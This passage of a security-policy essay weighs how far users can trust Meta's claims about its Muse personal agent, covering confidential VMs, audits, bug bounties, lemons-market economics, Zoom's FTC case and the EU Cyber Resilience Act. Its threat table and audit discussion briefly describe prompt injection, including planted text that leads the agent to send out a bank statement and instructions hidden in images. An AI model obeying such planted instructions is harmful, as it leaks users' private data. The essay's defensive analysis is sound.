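| Threat | Would the Confidential VM help? |
|---|---|
| A Meta employee tries to read a user's files | Yes, unless the employee can defeat the hardware or change the software |
| Another user's agent escapes from its VM and takes over the machine | Largely, because the host machine can't read the memory of the VMs it runs |
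| A court orders Meta to hand over a user's files | Yes, for files that Meta can't decrypt |
| Planted text makes the agent send out a bank statement | No, because the agent has legitimate access to the statement |
| An attacker gets root inside the user's own VM, as NebuSec did | No, because programs inside the VM work with decrypted data |
| Meta releases a version that copies users' data | Only if somebody examines that version and raises the alarm |

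Protection against VM escapes may prove as valuable as protection against employees, because Meta had to fix several escapes around the time of the launch. With AMD's technology, an attacker who controlled the host machine could still shut down other users' VMs but shouldn't be able to read them.

In the launch version, Muse's model runs on machines outside the VM. If only the VM were protected, Meta could still read the data on those machines. Private Processing avoids this by running its models in their own trusted execution environments, with attested connections between them. But when NCC Group reviewed it, it wrote summaries with Llama 3 8B, a model small enough to fit on one chip. Muse's model is probably much larger and spread over several chips. On the NVIDIA hardware that Private Processing uses, the fast link between chips isn't encrypted, although Meta says a newer generation supports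 encrypting it.

Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) describes early research into a design in which a small, trusted program decrypts a user's request just before the model processes it. A separate server releases the decryption key only after checking an attestation. Anthropic explains that not all AI chips fully support confidential computing, so for now it would still have to rely on its cloud providers to physically secure the machines.

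Key handling is harder for Muse than for WhatsApp's summaries because Muse is supposed to keep working when the user's phone is off, so a running VM has to hold the key in its protected memory. After a restart, the phone would presumably have to check the new attestation and send the key again. If Meta updated the software overnight, the agent might stop until the user woke up. Meta could avoid this by letting the old VM pass the key to the new one, and it could let people who lose their phones recover the key from a backup. Each option would give an attacker another way to get the key, so auditors would have to examine both.

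Hiding which machine belongs to whom will also be difficult. WhatsApp can send a request to any available VM because the VM keeps no data afterwards, whereas a Muse VM belongs to one person and contains that person's files. An insider who wanted a particular politician's data would probably find the right machine more easily, so physical attacks on the hardware would be a more serious threat to Muse than to WhatsApp's summaries.

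### Who pays the auditor

Meta was the auditor's client in both WhatsApp reviews. An auditor who wants to be hired again has some reason to be lenient, though these two reports suggest the effect needn't be large. Trail of Bits announced eight high-severity flaws in its client's product. Bakos Lang and colleagues told Meta that its terminology was misleading, and wrote that users must trust Meta not to add malicious behaviour to the parts that aren't open source. Security firms also depend on their reputations, so missing a flaw that becomes a scandal would hurt their business.

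The client's control of the scope is probably a bigger problem. NCC Group assessed Private Processing against seven assurances that Meta had specified. It didn't examine the services of Fastly, Cloudflare, AMD or NVIDIA, although the system depends on all four. It also excluded the code of other software that Meta's programs use, and didn't look closely at whether an insider could tamper with the build process. These limits are reasonable for 115 days of work, and NCC Group states them clearly in its report. But a company that announces only that it has "passed an independent audit" leaves them out. For Muse, an audit could cover the Confidential VM thoroughly without testing whether Sentinel stops an agent from leaking data through a web address.

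An audit also covers a product at only one moment. NCC Group read the code as it stood when its review began, and warns that the launched version may differ. Its report is dated 26 August 2025, about 30 weeks after the work began. Meta now updates the basic VM software weekly, and at that pace it would have released about 30 new versions in that time.

New features can matter more than the number of updates. When NCC Group did its review, WhatsApp sent the model only text, such as messages and captions. The reviewers warned that if Meta added images, an attacker could hide instructions in a picture and get an unsuspecting person to share it in a chat. In the October 2026 version of Meta's white paper, "messages" includes calls and media, and the system also supports web searches. *Meta AI’s Incognito Chat*, by Barczentewicz, discusses another product with the same kind of protection, a private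 mode for talking to Meta's assistant. Meta may have had all these additions reviewed, but NCC Group's report doesn't cover them.

Readers also see only the reports that a company allows to be published. The public version of NCC Group's report has some file paths blacked out, which is harmless, and it includes Meta's replies to the findings that remained open. But a company could also withhold a whole report. Suppose a product has serious flaws, but any one firm has a 25% chance of missing them. If the company commissions four independent reviews and publishes only the most favourable, it has a 1 − 0.75⁴ chance, or about 68%, of having a clean report to show. Its customers would see that report without knowing about the other three.

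The company can largely prevent this suspicion by announcing each audit before it begins, with the firm's name, the scope and a publication date. If no report appeared, people would know to ask why. For the parts that Meta keeps private, Bakos Lang and colleagues suggest leaving copies with a third party. If somebody later accused Meta of running a malicious version, that third party could help establish what had been running.

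Attestation could also make audits more useful. An auditor can publish the hash of the version it examined, and a user's app can compare it with the hash of the version it is connecting to. With weekly updates, the hashes would match for only about a week. But the log would show how many versions had appeared since the audit, and the firms with access to Muse's source code could review each set of changes instead of starting again. Meta told WIRED that these audits will be regular but did not say how often they will take place.

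## When a security claim deserves belief without an audit

Meta has promised outside audits for Muse, but people are already connecting their inboxes, with little more to go on than its published design and the record of its bounty. A vendor in this position could argue for trust as follows:

1. A precise public design makes claims that somebody could prove false.
2. Large rewards attract people who are able to do so.
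3. If an important claim were false, one of them would therefore find out.
4. The finding would become public.
5. So a claim that survives is probably true.

Sceptics argue on economic grounds that because people can't tell a secure product from an insecure one, a company gains little by making a secure one, and its assurances carry little information.

### Testing the vendor's argument

Meta's claims about its design are fairly precise, since outsiders could disprove four of the six if they were false. The exceptions are the claims about detecting prompt injection, for which Meta gives no rate, and about limiting employees' access. A detection rate would go out of date as soon as attackers changed their methods, but including a date and a description of the test would deal with most of that problem.

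There is good evidence that money attracts capable researchers. Reports of top-tier flaws rose tenfold after Google raised its rewards, and one researcher earned the full $300,000 from Meta. The same evidence counts against companies that pay much less, such as OpenAI, which offered up to $7,500 for flaws in agents. OpenAI could reply that breaking a famous product also brings publicity, which may be worth more to a security company than the reward.

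These people might still miss a serious falsehood. Ross Anderson, a security engineer at the University of Cambridge, gave the reason in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001). He imagines a product with a million bugs, each of which takes a billion hours of testing to find on average. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year finds about one bug. A defender with 10 million hours finds about 10,000, but has only about a 1% chance of finding the attacker's bug. (Anderson gives 100,000 bugs and 10%, but finding that many would take 100 million hours.) Even if only one bug in a hundred matters for security, the attacker needs far less effort than the defender.

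According to Anderson, one approach is to make the part that security depends on so small that people can find its bugs. A security claim therefore deserves more belief if it depends on a small component. Containment in Muse depends on the Linux kernel, which is enormous. A separate machine for credentials would be much easier to get right.

A false claim can also last for years when no obscure bug is involved. In 2020 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American law against deceptive business practices, alleged that the video-calling company Zoom had misled users about its encryption since at least 2016. Zoom advertised "end-to-end" encryption, meaning that only the people in a conversation can read it, but it kept keys that could have given it access to customers' meetings. According to the law firm Alston & Bird (2020), Zoom even repeated the claim to customers who asked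 about security. Zoom acknowledged the problem in April 2020, by which time it had 300 million users, up from 10 million the previous December. The claim was precise, public and important, yet it lasted more than three years. The attention brought by the new users probably helped to end it.

In Meta's defense, false claims about Muse didn't last nearly as long. NebuSec disproved three within three months of the launch. A bounty probably does expose false claims sooner when researchers can test them from their own accounts, but two cases are too few to tell how much sooner.

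The assumption that findings become public is weaker. Meta has described five of its 64 valid findings, and the public learned about the VM escapes from a leak. Meta's best reply is that it doesn't forbid researchers from publishing once it has had reasonable time to fix a flaw, and that a dramatic failure is hard to hide. The escapes reached the press less than six weeks after engineers started work on them. But whoever leaked the posts deserves the credit for that, and users can't count on another leak.

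The argument's conclusion applies to very little. Outsiders can test four of the claims, and three of those have been publicly refuted since the launch. The only one that hasn't is the claim that users are kept separate from one another, which careful researchers have legal reasons not to test fully.

Meta could answer that users should judge the process instead of the original claims. Outsiders found the flaws and reported them privately, NebuSec says Meta patched them, and no victims are known. This record makes it reasonable to think that Muse is safer than it was in September. It is weaker evidence for any particular claim about the current version, because the process would look just as healthy if several similar flaws remained.

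### The market for lemons

The sceptics' argument starts with used cars. Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, analysed a market in which sellers know how good their cars are and buyers don't. In his example, quality is spread evenly between 0 and 2. A car of quality x is worth x to its owner and 1.5x to a buyer, so every car ought to change hands. But at a price p, owners offer only the cars that are worth less than p to them, and the average quality on sale is p/2. To a buyer, such a car is worth

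1.5 × p/2 = 0.75p,

which is less than the price. Lowering the price doesn't help, because the better cars then leave the market and the average falls again. Nobody buys anything, although every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

Anderson uses an example about used cars to explain why bad security products drive out good ones. In the example, 100 good cars are worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones ("lemons") are worth $1,000 each. Buyers who can't tell them apart will at first pay $2,000, the average value. No owner of a good car will sell at that price, so the price drops to $1,000 and only lemons are sold.

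A company that spends an extra six months isolating its agent is in the same position as the owner of a good car. If a competitor can offer the same assurances without doing the work, the careful company loses six months of sales and gains nothing. Anderson adds that markets like software often reward the first company to arrive, which makes it rational to "ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3". This fits security expert Hed Kovetz's statement to CBS News that leading technology companies had rushed personal agents to market without sufficient security.

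Schneier (2007), in *A Security Market for Lemons*, describes one such product, Secustick, a storage device that was supposed to destroy its data if somebody tampered with it. The website Tweakers.net found that it had no self-destruct feature, that its password was easy to bypass and that it didn't encrypt the data. The *Cybersecurity Technology Efficacy Research Report V1.0* (2020) reports that even companies' own security chiefs can't evaluate what they buy because they lack information. If they can't, a consumer who wants help with the electricity bill is unlikely to be able to.

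In the model, some people also stay out of the market even though a good product would suit them. Kovetz says he would love an agent for his administrative work, but he doesn't trust Muse or OpenAI's dots with his email or bank details. If one of these products is secure enough for him, he and its maker both lose because he can't tell that it is.

But the market for agents hasn't collapsed. People downloaded Muse more than 3.4 million times within weeks. Akerlof's buyers know they might get a lemon, so they pay less, but many of Muse's users may believe the assurances or not think about security. That would be worse than Akerlof's model, because an insecure agent would then lose no sales.

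The mailing-list post *interesting paper on the economics of security* objects to Anderson's comparison of security products to used cars because each used car is unique. A buyer learns little about one car by inspecting another, but Muse's users all depend on much the same software, so one researcher can inspect it for millions of people who couldn't do so themselves. This difference favours the vendor and is probably the best answer to the sceptics, but it helps only if the researcher can publish, and frequent updates soon make the inspection out of date.

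Another objection is that sellers may know no more than buyers. The Financial Cryptography blog post *Ruminations on the State of the Security Nation* (2010) cites research by the consultancy Forrester, which found that nearly every company rated its own security controls as equally effective, although the number and cost of their incidents varied widely. A spike of VM escapes similarly surprised Meta's engineers less than two weeks before the launch. If this objection is right, a company's honesty isn't enough to make its claims reliable. Bounties would also have a value that the lemons model leaves out, because the company itself learns from them.

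### What could make an assurance credible

Akerlof also describes arrangements that make up for buyers' ignorance, including guarantees, brand names and licences. A guarantee moves the risk to the seller, who then has a reason to care about quality even if buyers can't see it. A bounty leaves the risk with users, because it pays the person who finds a flaw rather than the people the flaw harms. A promise to compensate users whose agent gives away their money would be much closer to a guarantee.

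The cost of a bounty distinguishes secure products from insecure ones only if the maker of an insecure product would be unwilling to pay it. Suppose bounty hunters could find 10 flaws in a secure agent and 200 in an insecure one. At Muse's mean reward of about $19,000, the two makers would pay $190,000 and $3.8 million. The larger sum is little more than a dollar for each download of Muse. An insecure company that expected to earn more than that by looking secure would offer the same bounty. It could also reduce its payouts by narrowing the scope or giving findings low ratings.

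Bad publicity probably hurts a company much more than paying rewards does. A promise to publish every valid finding within a fixed time, whatever its severity, would be easy for a company that expected 10 findings and painful for one that expected 200. Buyers could therefore learn more from such a promise than from a higher maximum reward. Similarly, the company with the lowest measured rate of successful attacks has a reason to publish it, and the company with the next lowest then has a reason to publish too, so that buyers don't assume it is among the worst. Silence about a rate would then be a bad sign. Google measures how often attacks on Chrome's agent succeed but hasn't reported the result. Its silence may not mean much yet, because there is no standard test, and a company that published an honest 1% might only frighten people who use other, less secure agents.

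A vendor can also point to its reputation. Meta puts its name on Muse, and Akerlof notes that customers can retaliate against a brand that disappoints them by not buying from the company again. This gives Meta a strong reason to avoid a scandal. But customers can retaliate only if they know what went wrong and whose fault it was. Someone whose bank details are stolen may not know whether they leaked from Muse, the bank or an old laptop. Reputation therefore protects users best against failures that would become public anyway, and it gives a company a reason to hide the others.

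The vendor can reply that the sceptics' argument also applies to audits, since the vendor usually chooses and pays the auditor. Anderson makes this point himself. Under the Orange Book, an American scheme, the government evaluated the products it was going to rely on. A later European scheme made the vendor pay, and the international Common Criteria kept that rule. Vendors then had a reason to look for the evaluator who would ask the fewest questions. The threat of losing a licence was supposed to keep evaluators honest, but Anderson found the results unsatisfactory in all of the half-dozen or so disputed cases he had worked on. Anderson and Moore later wrote that some evaluation schemes were so badly run that "approved" products were less secure than random ones.

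This is a good argument against trusting a certificate, but a weaker one against published reports. Meta was also the client for the two audits of WhatsApp's Private Processing, but readers can examine the published findings instead of relying on the auditors' approval.

### Which evidence suits which claim

A security claim is reasonable to believe without an audit if outsiders could have tested it on something close to the current version, had a good reason to try, and were free to publish what they found. Few products meet these conditions for all their claims, so it makes more sense to judge each claim separately.

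| Claim | Evidence that could support it | What that evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Code in the container can't get out, and the agent never sees real credentials | A well-paid bounty on the live product, with published findings | Flaws that nobody has found, and changes since the last serious attempt |
| Every outgoing action passes the check | A bounty to find gaps, and access to the code to see whether the list of routes is complete | New routes that appear when the company adds a feature |
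| One user can't reach another's data | A bounty in which the company supplies machines that researchers may safely break, and an inside review of the shared systems | Rare mix-ups that happen without an attack |
| The agent resists planted instructions | Attack success rates measured by outsiders who can adapt their attacks, with the number of attempts and false alarms | Methods that the testers didn't think of |
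| The servers run the published software, and employees can't read what it is processing | Attestation, a public log and somebody who examines the software | Bugs in that software, and attacks on the hardware |
| Employees who are able to read data do so only when the rules allow | Inside access to records and staff | Misuse that left no record |
| No criminal used a flaw before the company fixed it | Inside access to records from the whole period | Intrusions that the records didn't capture |

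A bounty is most useful for the claims in the first row. If Meta's rewards stay high and a year passes without another container escape, users will have a fair reason to believe the containment claim, though not to treat it as certain.

How much evidence people need also depends on what they connect to the agent. If it can read only an account that receives newsletters, they can accept most of these claims on trust, because a false one would do little harm. Someone who connects a main inbox and a payment card is relying on nearly every claim in the table being true.

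### Punishing false claims after the fact

American deception law discourages companies from making precise claims they know are false. It also makes precise claims slightly more informative, because a company that promises "end-to-end" encryption takes a legal risk that a company promising "strong protection" mostly avoids. However, cautious lawyers may prefer the vaguer promise, which is less useful to buyers.

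Besides the encryption claims, the FTC's complaint against Zoom covered meeting recordings. Zoom had said it encrypted them as soon as a meeting ended, but some allegedly stayed unencrypted on its servers for up to 60 days. The complaint also covered software that Zoom had secretly installed on Macs in July 2018 to bypass a safeguard in Apple's browser. The software stayed there even after users deleted Zoom. Apple removed it in July 2019, about sixteen months before the FTC announced its settlement.

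The settlement didn't require Zoom to pay anything, according to Ad Law Access' *Zoom Agrees to Settle FTC's Data Security Charges* (2020). The FTC's commissioners approved it 3–2 and finalised it by the same vote in January 2021. Rohit Chopra, one of the dissenters, criticised it for giving customers no direct notice or relief, according to Kelley Drye's *Zoom Agrees to Settle FTC's Data Security Charges* (2020). If Zoom broke the final order, it could face a penalty of up to $43,280 per violation. That is less than half of what Meta paid for one prompt injection, though a company that misled many people might commit many violations.

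The order may have been more useful for the inside access it created. Zoom has to review its software updates for security flaws before release and hire an independent assessor every two years. JD Supra reports that the assessments continue for twenty years and that assessors review documents and interview people to find weaknesses and failures to comply. The FTC can approve the choice of assessor, which makes it harder for Zoom to pick a lenient one. But these assessments examine a company's security program as a whole and may not test each claim the company makes to customers. Kelley Drye also reports that one proposed reform of the FTC's work was to determine whether third-party assessments are effective. For buyers, the main limitation is that Zoom's assessments began only after years of false claims.

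### How far Europe's reporting duties reach

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for products with digital elements, meaning hardware and software that connect to a device or network. Most of the Act applies from 11 December 2027, but the duty to report certain flaws and incidents began on 11 September 2026, three days after Muse launched.

Whether the act covers a cloud agent depends partly on how people use it. Heuking's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) explains that under guidance the European Commission adopted in July, the act covers apps that people install, but software that runs only on a company's servers and is opened in a browser is not a product in itself. The act also covers a product's "remote data processing", which the European Union's *Article 3 Definitions* (2024) defines as processing at a distance by software that the manufacturer designed, or had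 designed under its responsibility, and that the product needs to perform one of its functions.

Muse's Android and Mac apps could do very little without the user's VM, so if Meta offers them in the EU, much of the cloud side of Muse probably counts as part of the product. An identical agent available only through a browser would probably fall outside the act, although a flaw in it would be just as harmful. Google's agent is part of an installed browser, so the act clearly covers at least that part of it.

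The boundary inside the company's cloud is harder to draw. The March draft of the European Commission's *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026) uses a banking app as an example. The servers that the app connects to directly count as part of the product. The ledger behind them doesn't, though the bank still has to consider what would happen if somebody broke into it. The draft also excludes the underlying hardware from the product and treats the software that runs a cloud provider's VMs as an outside component. Meta runs Muse on its own infrastructure, so it isn't obvious whether a VM escape would fall inside the product boundary. The guidance isn't legally binding, and according to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), the Commission may address the act's overlap with the EU's AI Act later.

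Even for a covered product, manufacturers have to report only actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents affecting the product's security. A flaw reported through a bounty doesn't count as actively exploited if nobody has used it against real victims, so most bounty findings would stay as private as they are now. The definition of a severe incident is broader and includes events that may harm a product's ability to keep sensitive data confidential. If Muse really had sent one customer's bank balances to another, Meta might have had to report it even without an attack.

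A manufacturer has to send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the event and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The final report on an exploited vulnerability is due within 14 days after a fix or other remedy becomes available. These reports go to a national incident response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, rather than to the public. But the manufacturer also has to tell affected users about the problem and what they can do about it. If it doesn't, the authorities may do so, according to Heuking. These notices would give users some of the information they lack when fixes go unpublished.

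The reporting period starts only when the manufacturer is reasonably certain that exploitation or an incident has occurred. The Commission says a company may not delay its assessment to postpone that start, but a company that keeps poor records may never reach that certainty. A user who receives no notice can infer at most that the company hasn't detected an attack on their data.

From December 2027, the act will also require manufacturers to assess their products' risks. They will have to test the products regularly and deal with vulnerabilities, generally for at least five years. These duties concern the security of the product itself, so they should matter more to users of agents than the reporting rules do.

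American state bills on AI audits have less to do with a product's security design. Illinois SB 315 deals with the catastrophic harm that the most capable models might cause and how their developers manage that risk. California AB 1405 deals with auditors' enrolment with the state and their conduct. Such rules could make it harder for companies to shop for a lenient auditor, but they don't specify what an audit of a personal agent must cover.
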